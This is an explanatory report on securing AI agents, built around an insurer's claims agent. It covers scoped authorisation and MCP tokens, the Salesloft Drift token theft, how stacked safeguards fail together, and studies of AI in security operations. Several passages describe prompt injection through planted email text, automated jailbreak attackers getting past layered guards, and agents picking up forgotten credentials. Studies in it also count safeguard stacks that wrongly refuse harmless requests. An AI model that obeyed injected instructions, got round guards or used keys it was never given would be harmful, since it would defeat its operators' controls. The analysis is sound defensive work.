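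Red Hat recommends checking authorisation twice, once in the software that runs the agent and again at the tool. The tool's check still works if a planted instruction or a configuration mistake gets a request past the agent's software. But both checks may trust the same authorisation server, and if that server issues a token with too broad a scope, both will accept it.

### The overlap of three sets of rights

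The agent should be able to do only what Priya may do, what the agent may do and what this task requires. If *U* is the set of the user's rights, *A* the agent's rights and *T* the task's scope, the agent's effective rights are their intersection:

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*.

For the £80 refund, the sets might look like this:

| Right | Priya | Claims agent | This task | Effective right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
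| Open policy records | Motor customers | All customers | One motor customer | One motor customer |
| Issue refunds to the account on file | Up to £500 | Up to £200 | Up to £80 | Up to £80 |
| Change bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open fraud investigation files | No | Yes | No | No |

If the insurer ignored Priya's rights, a clerk could use the agent to read fraud files that clerks aren't allowed to open, which is the confused deputy problem again. If it ignored the agent's rights, an agent working for the finance director would have all the director's access. If it ignored the task's scope, an instruction planted in one email could make the agent refund every motor customer up to £200. With all three limits in place, the refund tool can at most pay one customer £80 that the insurer didn't owe.

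The scope of the agent's access has to come from data an attacker can't write. If the model chose the scope after reading the customer's email, text planted in the email could make the model request more access. The insurer's software can instead set the scope from the record Priya opened and the overcharge in the billing system.

When the agent works through the inbox overnight, no clerk is signed in, so it can't act with a user's rights. Using the agent's own rights instead would remove a limit when nobody is watching. Under the NCSC's reduced-privilege rule, the refund would have to wait for a clerk. A familiar address on the email shouldn't change this, because senders can forge addresses.

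Keeping an agent's scope narrow is harder on long tasks. An agent may find halfway through that it needs another permission, and requesting it is called step-up authorisation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients following the protocol's July revision should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for more. This avoids interrupting the work, but permissions accumulate. An agent that needed customer records for its second step may still have access to them at its tenth, when it opens a malicious web page. If a task can be divided into distinct steps, using a separate token for each would be safer.

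### Passing rights to tools and other agents

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million, a fourfold increase this year. That figure counts repeat downloads, but it suggests MCP's rules now affect a large share of agents.

Under MCP, the refund tool would be a server and the agent's software its client. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires the client to state which server it wants a token for, and the server to check that each token it receives was meant for it. Suppose the agent also uses an address-lookup tool run by another company. A dishonest employee of that company could take the token the agent sent with an address search and try it on the refund tool, which might accept it if it skipped this check. Both requirements predate the July revision, but WorkOS (2026), which sells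 login software, says developers still widely omit them.

The July revision also requires clients to verify which authorisation server a response came from. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this stops a class of attacks in which a client mistakes one server for another. An extension that the Model Context Protocol blog describes as stable lets employers control access to MCP servers centrally instead of leaving each employee to approve each tool.

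However, authorisation remains optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Authorization* (2025) also advised against using its rules for tools that communicate with the agent through a channel on the same computer. Those tools typically take their credentials from the computer's settings, where the forgotten keys that concern NIST tend to accumulate.

MCP also forbids a tool from forwarding the agent's token to another service. To call the bank, the refund tool needs a different token, and tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) pointed out in May that the specification left developers to work out how to get one on the user's behalf. The easy solution is to give the refund tool a powerful credential of its own, but then the bank can't tell whether Priya, another clerk or nobody asked for the payment.

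The same thing can happen when the claims agent passes work to the payments agent. Ideally the payments agent's rights would join the intersection, giving *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *T*, so permissions could shrink along the chain but never grow. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry this information through a chain of people and agents.

### Short-lived credentials and revocation

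If a thief copies a token valid for 15 minutes at a random moment, it will work for another seven and a half minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a token valid for 90 days. A 15-minute token found in an old log file will almost certainly have expired.

The risk doesn't fall by a factor of 8,640, though, because an automated attacker may need only seconds, and Binance's money was gone in about four minutes. An attacker who controls the agent's computer can also wait for the agent to obtain new tokens. Agents on long tasks often have a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that software exchanges for new access tokens. The 15-minute limit adds little protection if the company leaves the refresh token unprotected.

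Developers can make stolen tokens less useful by tying each one to a cryptographic key. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent's software has to prove it holds the key whenever it uses the token, so a thief who copied only the token can't use it. DPoP doesn't help against prompt injection, because a deceived agent still uses its own valid token and key.

Revocation cancels a credential before it expires, but a tool that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. The tool can check every token with the authorisation server, but this adds a delay and stops work if the server fails. Alternatively, the company can keep token lifetimes short and accept that a cancelled token may work for a few more minutes. For the insurer, it makes sense to check with the server for refunds and rely on expiry for policy lookups.

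### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat tool from the sales software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated the thefts, said they ran from 8 August to at least 18 August and might have affected more than 700 organisations.

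Salesloft later said that the attackers had been inside its GitHub account between March and June, and had then reached Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens. With the tokens, they didn't need to deceive Drift's model, and because customers had already approved the connection, they didn't need a password or login code either. They searched the copied records for passwords and cloud access keys, which could open other systems. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, which cut off every customer's connection at once.

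Okta, which sells identity software, had also connected Drift to Salesforce. It reported that the attackers tried to use its token but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. The same attackers succeeded elsewhere with tokens from the same source, which is good evidence for restricting where a token works. A narrower scope would also have helped the other customers by limiting which records the tokens could open.

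Old passwords cause similar trouble. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the office that audits the US government for Congress, describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services in February. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to break into several devices, which had weak passwords and no second login step.

### Inventories of agents

A company can revoke a credential only if it knows the credential exists. Even then it may delete the wrong one, as Cline did. An inventory would list each agent's purpose, tools, credentials and expiry date, along with the name of the person responsible for it. The insurer could then disable an agent when its project ends or its owner leaves. Companies already use a standard called SCIM to create and remove employees' accounts across many systems, and Booth and colleagues say it could do the same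 for agents.

Agents that employees run on their own computers are the hardest to list, because these agents may not have separate accounts. Large organisations also struggle to agree on a single register. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that the US government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across agencies.

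Data on how many companies control their agents' access is poor. Shaping Tomorrow's *Identity Before Capability* (2026) repeats figures cited by Okta, in which 22 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities and 88 per cent reported security incidents involving agents, whether confirmed or only suspected. Okta sells a product for managing agents' identities, and the figures come with no sample size. The 22 per cent figure is consistent with the shortcuts that NIST describes, but it isn't reliable enough for a precise estimate.

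### Standards at the end of 2026

An insurer that wants one agent to work for one signed-in employee can build the system from existing standards. Long chains of agents, and agents that belong to somebody else, are harder to handle. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, makes a similar distinction between today's simple uses and more autonomous agents. The foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in. OpenID Foundation (2026) told the US government in March that people and agents expect more fine-grained access control than organisations have deployed. Even a good standard may not help the insurer if its twenty-year-old policy database offers only full access or none.

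NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems with industry, is preparing its own demonstration project on agents. It published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It has since released a summary of the comments and a collection of online resources, and in October it added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, the demonstration was still at the planning stage, and NCCoE was still inviting comments in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

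Guidance on tokens is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, nine months after publishing a draft. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes recommendations on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The recommendations are for government agencies and cloud providers, but an insurer's agents use the same kinds of token. The IETF is also revising its advice on JSON Web Tokens, the format many of these systems use. The August version, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), is still a draft.

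Customers' own agents remain largely outside this work. NIST's project will begin with agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. If a policyholder gives a personal AI assistant the password to the insurer's website, the insurer sees an ordinary customer login and may have no way to tell that software is using it. NIST notes that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would tie an agent to its user. Until those credentials are available, the insurer can at least ask for a fresh confirmation before anyone changes the bank account on file through the site.

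### Misuse of legitimate rights

One reader objected in a comment on NIST's August post that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. If a customer invents the £80 overcharge and the billing records are wrong, the money goes to someone who shouldn't have it, even though Priya's login is genuine, the token is valid and the scope is narrow. Narrower permissions reduce the loss from each such mistake, but the agent needs some permissions to be useful.

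Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Chu treats this as a basic difference between agents and models that only answer questions. The claims agent is allowed to read medical reports and email customers, so it can send a report to the wrong person. Information-flow rules can block some of these combinations, which separate checks on each permission would miss. Booth and colleagues raise the related problem that an agent may combine records into an answer more sensitive than any of them alone, and it isn't clear how software should decide whether the user is allowed to see it.

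An agent may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a flaw or pick up a forgotten credential while pursuing its goal. If the insurer's agent can read a folder containing an administrator's key, the intersection of rights no longer limits it once it uses that key. Limiting the agent therefore includes removing old keys from shared storage, even though those keys were never issued to it.

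After a bad refund, the log would record that Priya made the request, the claims agent acted on it and the tool accepted a valid token. To find out why the agent made the payment, an investigator would also need the email and other text the model had read, so the insurer has to store them with the payment record and restrict access to both.

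## How much protection stacked layers add

A fraudster's email now has to get past a hardened model, filters, an action gate and narrow permissions before the insurer loses any money. The usual argument for such a stack is that miss rates multiply, so two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ would together miss *p*₁ × *p*₂ of attacks. If a filter and a gate each miss 10 per cent, for example, the gate should stop nine-tenths of what the filter lets through, leaving 1 per cent of attacks.

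Multiplying the layers' failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always failed on the same occasions, they would fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection. The paper compares seven ways of making AI systems safe and tentatively concludes that they share many weaknesses. It bases this conclusion on argument rather than tests, so it gives no figure for the overlap between real safeguards.

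### The exact joint miss rate

Correlated failure means that two layers miss the same attacks more often than chance would predict. The correlation *r* measures this overlap. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks. The joint miss rate is then

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

This follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two layers that face the same attacks. For two layers that each miss 10 per cent, the square root equals 0.09. The joint miss rate is then 1 per cent if *r* is 0, 1.9 per cent if *r* is 0.1, and 5.5 per cent if *r* is 0.5, so even a weak correlation nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through.

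A low *r* can also mislead when one layer is much stronger than the other. Suppose the gate misses 1 per cent of attacks and the filter misses 50 per cent, including everything the gate misses. The filter then adds nothing, but *r* is only about 0.1 because the gate stops most of the attacks that the filter misses. It is therefore also worth comparing the joint miss rate with the stronger layer's own miss rate.

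### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and a voting system compares the results. The method depends on the programs making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of one program. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

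Eckhardt and Lee had suggested in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a layer misses a particular attack, and let *p* be the average of θ over all attacks. If two layers are built in the same way, their joint miss rate is the average of θ², which equals *p*² plus the variance of θ. The variance is positive whenever some attacks are harder than others, so the joint miss rate is then higher than the *p*² we would get by multiplying the layers' individual miss rates.

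For example, suppose each of two filters misses 1 per cent of easy attacks and 91 per cent of hard ones, and a tenth of attacks are hard. Each filter misses 10 per cent overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both filters miss 8.3 per cent of attacks (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91²).

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods. The covariance of the two layers' θ values replaces the variance, and it is smaller if different inputs are hard for each layer. If the second filter in the example were weak against a different tenth of the attacks, the joint miss rate would fall to 0.19 per cent. This is lower than the rate for independent layers, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also states that a negative covariance gives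 a better result than independence. A company choosing a second layer should therefore look for one that is weak against different attacks from the first, which buying from a different supplier doesn't guarantee.

### Fixed rules and language models as gates

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured these overlaps for action gates in October. The test used 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which the gates should block. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). The results for four of the pairs of gates follow.

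| Gates | Missed alone | Predicted joint misses | Measured joint misses | *r* | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.02 | 2.1 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | −0.04 | 2.1 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 0.60 | 1.2 |

The last column is Yang's estimate of how many independent layers would give the same protection:

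ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate).

The effective number of independent layers in a pair is the log of their joint miss rate divided by the log of the geometric mean of their individual miss rates, √(*p*₁*p*₂). For the rules and Opus, this is ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119), or about 2.1. For Haiku and Opus, it is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent layer would.

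Like *r*, this count can mislead when one gate is very weak. Yang also tried a list of 50 patterns that missed 86 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. For this list paired with a judge, the count would be at least 1.83 even if the list caught nothing the judge missed.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model together were worth only 1.26 layers on Yang's stricter count, about the same as two Claude models. Improving one gate didn't necessarily improve the stack either. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule gate's own miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

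A gate could mark an action for human review, and the stricter count treats these escalations as misses. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if a person stops every escalated action and 9.8 per cent if nobody reads the escalations. The rules are a better addition to the three Claude judges than GPT-5.5 in both cases, but the gap is much larger without a reviewer. With a reliable reviewer, GPT-5.5 caught 21 of the 26 actions the Claude judges had missed, and the rules caught 22. Without one, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 32 and the rules caught 28. The figures without a reviewer are the relevant ones for an insurer with nobody on duty overnight.

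The advantage of mixing rules and judges is well supported in Yang's data, but its size is uncertain. Only seven actions got past both the rules and Opus, and Yang couldn't establish that the two were independent. The rules and test sets also came from Yang's project, which used some of the test cases to improve the rules. On one set covering unfamiliar areas such as cloud systems and databases, the rules missed 53 per cent. On risky code snippets from another team, every gate missed most cases, and pairing the rules with a judge gave results about halfway between those expected from complete overlap and from independence.

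Most importantly, the 560 actions were fixed in advance, so no attacker adapted to the gates. A real attacker who learned the rules could look for an action that the rules don't cover and the judge accepts. The figure of 2.1 layers applies to ordinary dangerous actions, such as an agent's mistakes or a careless attack, and may be far too high for a determined fraudster.

### Seven safeguards under attack

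Attackers did adapt in the experiments in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026), which studied jailbreaks, or attempts by a user to get forbidden content from a model. The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and had automated attackers try to get it to fulfil 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included two statistical text filters, two probes, a safety instruction, a layer that sent the model several altered copies of a message and compared its replies, and a guard classifier that checked requests and replies.

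Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

1. How often two safeguards fail on the same harmful request, when the attacker tailors the wording to each safeguard separately.
2. How often two safeguards fail on the same message.
3. How often an attacker gets past the whole stack.

The joint-failure formula describes the second quantity, which Yang also measured. A company deploying a stack needs to know the third, and neither of the others determines it.

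On the first quantity, pairs of safeguards other than the guard had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same attack on the model with no safeguards, the successes in separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that by more than 0.03, which is well within the variation between runs. The safeguards were therefore not independent, but their correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, since repeated attacks on an undefended model were about as correlated. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and allowing for this removed 71 per cent of the correlation.

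The correlation between two layers can also be misleading. One text filter and one probe were perfectly correlated on 800 attack messages because neither blocked any of them. A tester who had not also run the messages through the undefended model might have concluded that the two shared a blind spot, when neither had any effect.

For the third quantity, the stack without the guard is the most informative, because the guard stopped so many attacks that it hid the effect of the other layers. Each of the other six safeguards, tested alone, let through between 65 and 75 per cent of attacks. Multiplying their rates predicts that 14 per cent would get past all six. When each safeguard was attacked separately, 47 per cent of requests got past every one. When the attacker faced the assembled stack, 57 per cent succeeded. The six layers together therefore let through only 7 percentage points fewer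 attacks than the strongest one alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47 and 57 per cent to interactions between the layers, but luck in the attacks may explain part of it. Attacks on the undefended model succeeded 74 per cent of the time, and with a correlation of 0.62, the formula gives a 67 per cent chance that two attacks on the same request both succeed. Counting only the requests that succeed in every run therefore makes a system look safer even when it has no safeguards. Either way, a company shouldn't estimate the strength of a stack from separate tests of its layers.

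The guard appeared to be the one strong layer, cutting the first attacker's success rate from 74 to 3 per cent. But it barely hindered a second automated attacker, which tried about a thirtieth as many messages and succeeded 19 per cent of the time against the guard, compared with 22 per cent without any safeguard. This comparison is slightly biased against the guard, because attacks on a safeguard began with messages developed against the undefended model. A company that had tested only against the first attacker would still have badly overestimated the guard.

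Adding a layer can reduce missed attacks, but it can also increase false refusals, because any one layer can block a harmless message. If two layers independently refuse fractions *f*₁ and *f*₂ of harmless messages, together they refuse 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂). The combined rate is lower if the layers tend to refuse the same harmless messages.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, and at least one safeguard refused 60 of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads or how it produces its answer, so together they can make the model refuse a request that it would have answered under either one alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, which were chosen to test for excessive caution. Ordinary customers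 would be refused less often, but the results show that a company also can't work out a stack's false refusals by testing each safeguard separately.

On a second model, Llama-2, 6.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against the six-layer stack, again more than the separate tests predicted (1.3 per cent). These results come from jailbreaks on old, small models, so the percentages may not apply to planted instructions or to a current agent.

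### What NIST's proof establishes

According to NIST, a proof it announced in June shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every malicious prompt. If that is right, adding layers can never make a system completely secure. The underlying paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026 and adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

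Vassilev assumes that a policy makes some prompts unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt with harmless words. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument then has three steps:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
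2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then go through all prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
3. This program has a fixed part plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n*. It outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any unacceptable prompt.

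Every checker of this kind therefore leaves some true statements about unacceptable prompts unproved, but the guardrails may still block those prompts. The unproved statements are about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a message without proving anything about it. For example, a filter that rejected every email would stop every emailed attack, although it would be useless to the insurer.

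To conclude that some attack always gets through, Vassilev needs a further premise, such as that no useful filter can perfectly separate harmful from harmless wording. This premise is plausible, and both Vassilev's examples of ambiguous language and the record of broken defences support it, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem's version for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text, is weaker still. In one of its two cases, the chosen statement is false, so the checker is right not to accept it.

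The proof also doesn't show how often a stack will miss attacks, which could be one time in a billion or half the time. And it doesn't affect limits that don't depend on judging a prompt. If the refund tool is capped at £80, no email can make it pay more.

NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when one succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have. This is good advice, but the evidence for it comes mainly from experience. Vassilev writes only that updating a policy with newly found attacks "may be effective". The guard classifier performed poorly against a second attacker, which is a more direct reason to keep testing.

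### What to measure before adding a layer

The most useful measure of a new layer is the share it catches of the attacks that the existing stack misses. If the stack misses a share *p* of attacks and the new layer misses a share *m* of those, the overall miss rate falls from *p* to *pm*. In Yang's test, Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. Haiku caught 30 of them and the rules caught 52, although Haiku had the lower miss rate when tested alone. The insurer could run the same comparison by saving every attack that gets past its current safeguards in testing and trying each candidate layer on them.

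The combined miss rate of a good stack is harder to measure because so few attacks get through. If two layers each miss 1 per cent of attacks and fail independently, a tester would need about 100,000 attacks to see ten get past both. The insurer is unlikely to have that many realistic examples, so it should treat a very low predicted miss rate as a guess.

The insurer then has to test the assembled system, because layers can interact. It needs to let at least two kinds of attacker adapt to the full stack, and to repeat the same attacks with the new layer switched off. It also needs to run a large sample of genuine customer email through the full stack and count the honest claims the stack delays or refuses. If the system escalates some cases to a clerk, the insurer should count those as stopped only if a clerk will read them in time.

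The results also become outdated when a supplier changes a model. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the recorded model name was the only sign of the switch. Performance can differ greatly between versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 under somewhat different test conditions. The insurer should log which model handled each request so it knows when to repeat its tests.

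## AI in detecting and responding to intrusions

An attack that gets past every layer does less harm if somebody notices it soon. Security operations centres are responsible for noticing attacks, but many have more work than they can do. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports from Microsoft's internal data that an organisation can face up to 232 incidents a day and that its staff never resolve 51 per cent of them. An incident is a group of related alerts that software has combined into one case. AI can process far more incidents than people can, but whether the organisation ends up safer depends mainly on which alerts the AI closes by mistake.

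### One alert from log to report

Suppose someone signs in as Priya, the claims clerk, at 2 a.m. on a Sunday from a country where she has never worked, and starts downloading policy records. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from the insurer's computers and checks them against detection rules. One rule flags sign-ins from new countries, so the system raises an alert.

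| Step | Older automation | LLM agents now | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Indexes records for searching | Turn a question into a log search | Sign-in and download records |
| Detection | Matches rules, or scores departures from Priya's habits | Write rules and look for activity that the rules missed | The rule that fired, or a score |
| Triage | Groups and ranks alerts | Gather context, then propose to close or escalate | A verdict with reasons |
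| Investigation | Links events by a fixed method | Choose each search in the light of the last | A timeline that cites records |
| Containment | Follows a fixed script, such as locking the account | Recommend an action or, if allowed, take it | The action and its target |
| Report | Fills in a template | Draft the text | A draft with its evidence |

The biggest change is in triage and investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the older tools, some of which learn the usual sequence of log entries and flag departures from it, while others group related alerts or map which programs started other programs or opened files. With all of these tools, the analyst has to decide what else to look up when the answer is unclear.

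In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers investigated alerts themselves as analysts in a university SOC. For a typical alert, they checked an outside address with reputation services, searched the SIEM for the internal address that had contacted it, used another tool to find which device had that internal address at the time, and looked up the device's owner. Each search needed the result of the previous one, and they spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The team built an agent called the Companion to run the searches and draft the report. Its tools are read-only, so a mistaken run can waste an investigation without changing anything.

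Agents can also improve detection by writing detection rules. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on this task and found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the best closed ones. A SOC could therefore do this work on its own machines without sending its logs to a supplier.

Microsoft's detection agent starts from an existing incident and looks for activity that no alert covers. It gathers records about the accounts and devices involved, repeats the search for anything new it finds, and tests possible explanations, including innocent ones. Microsoft reports that customers judged 80.1 per cent of the agent's alerts correct over 120 days, and that a typical investigation took 28 minutes and $2.04 in model costs. The 80.1 per cent figure is based on 1,088 grades from 208 organisations, out of tens of thousands that have the agent.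 Customers can grade only the alerts the agent raises, so the figure doesn't show how much it misses.

### Attacks that agents miss

Researchers can count the attack alerts an AI agent misses if they stage the attack themselves. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. They tested five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. The best missed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2 per cent.

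Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. In one design, the agent dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one returned records. An empty result may mean only that the agent looked in the wrong place. Telling the model to review its own work made the results worse. One such design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

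The team then built AIDA, in which one model investigates and reaches a verdict, a second challenges that verdict without seeing the first model's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires a more complete investigation than escalating it. AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts to people, slightly more than the 18.0 per cent that were real attacks. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about $0.11.

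However, this sample makes AIDA look better than it is. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA did. Nobody would have known that in advance, but it suggests that the alerts were fairly easy to tell apart. AIDA also missed one of only two alerts in which the intruder gained extra privileges. The debate between models may also matter less than the design suggests. On 300 of the alerts, the first model alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system did. The only improvement from adding the other two models was a drop in false alarms from five to one.

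Investigation is harder than triage because the agent has to work out everything the intruder did. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logs from published accounts of real intrusions and gave agents three leads, only one of which came from the attack. On average, eleven models found enough evidence to establish 44.3 per cent of the attacker's actions that the logs could prove, but cited enough in their reports to establish only 25.0 per cent. With complete logs, GPT-6 Astra found evidence for 80.3 per cent of the actions. A fixed set of opening searches found evidence for 16.4 per cent.

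Removing the network logs barely changed the average share of actions that the reports supported. But more than a third of the actions supported before were no longer supported, even though the remaining logs could still prove them. The insurer might receive two reports that look equally thorough but leave out different computers. If the SOC cleaned only the computers in the report, the intruder could keep access to the others.

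Agents also mistake harmless activity for part of an attack. The security company Legion Security built simulated firms in which employees travel, work late and download files in bulk, so harmless activity often resembles the activity in Priya's alert. Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) found in *LEGION* that five agent designs caught 82 to 88 per cent of the addresses and domains involved in 74 kinds of attack. But between 28 and 39 per cent of those they reported were unrelated to the attack. An insurer that blocked everything on such a list would cut off some of its own suppliers.

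### Analysts with and without AI

Measurement of AI in live SOCs began with a Microsoft field study. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for analysts, with 88 similar ones that had not. The first two months showed no clear difference. In the third, adopters resolved incidents about 30 per cent faster, a result that only just reached statistical significance. Adopters may also have hired more staff at the same time, so the researchers did not claim that Copilot caused the change. They timed each incident from when an analyst opened it, which excludes waiting time, and did not measure whether analysts reached the right answer.

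*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a ten-month study of how 45 analysts at one organisation used GPT-4. They used it mostly to understand what they were looking at. The largest group of their 3,090 queries, 31 per cent, was about what commands meant.

Randomised trials deal with the hiring problem by assigning people to the tool by chance. Edelman, Bono and colleagues ran an early laboratory trial on four tasks (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*). The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, tested an agent from Dropzone AI, a member company that supported the project. Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by employees (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*).

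| Study | Sample and task | Speed with AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, 2024 (Microsoft) | Laboratory, four tasks | 23% less time | Improved |
| Bono and colleagues, 2024 (Microsoft) | 95,522 incidents, 177 organisations | 30% less time in month three | Not measured |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 (vendor-supported) | 148 participants, two simulated alerts | 45% and 61% less time | Higher, but reports disagree |
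| Bono, 2025 (Microsoft) | 167 analysts, 25 emails each | 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | Found 88% of malicious emails, against 79% |
| Banstola and colleagues, 2026 | Six analysts, 108 real tickets | 30–50% less time, by estimate | Not measured |

The accuracy results for Dropzone's agent are uncertain because two accounts differ on how well analysts did without it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that analysts with the agent were right 97 and 85 per cent of the time on the two alerts, compared with 68 and 63 per cent for those without it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86 and 81 per cent for the unaided group. The gain was between 4 and 29 percentage points, depending on the alert and the account.

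In the product, the agent closes every email it judges harmless without an analyst reading it, and this accounted for 83 per cent of the gain behind Bono's factor of 6.5. Analysts with the agent didn't read emails significantly faster. The factor also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the trial's 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. Bono calculated that the factor would be 3.1 with a less accurate agent and malicious emails making up a fifth of the total.

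The university study was small but used real tickets. The three busiest analysts closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes with the Companion. Two of those times compare well with the analysts' estimates for working by hand. The third analyst had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the records don't show a saving for that analyst. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion.

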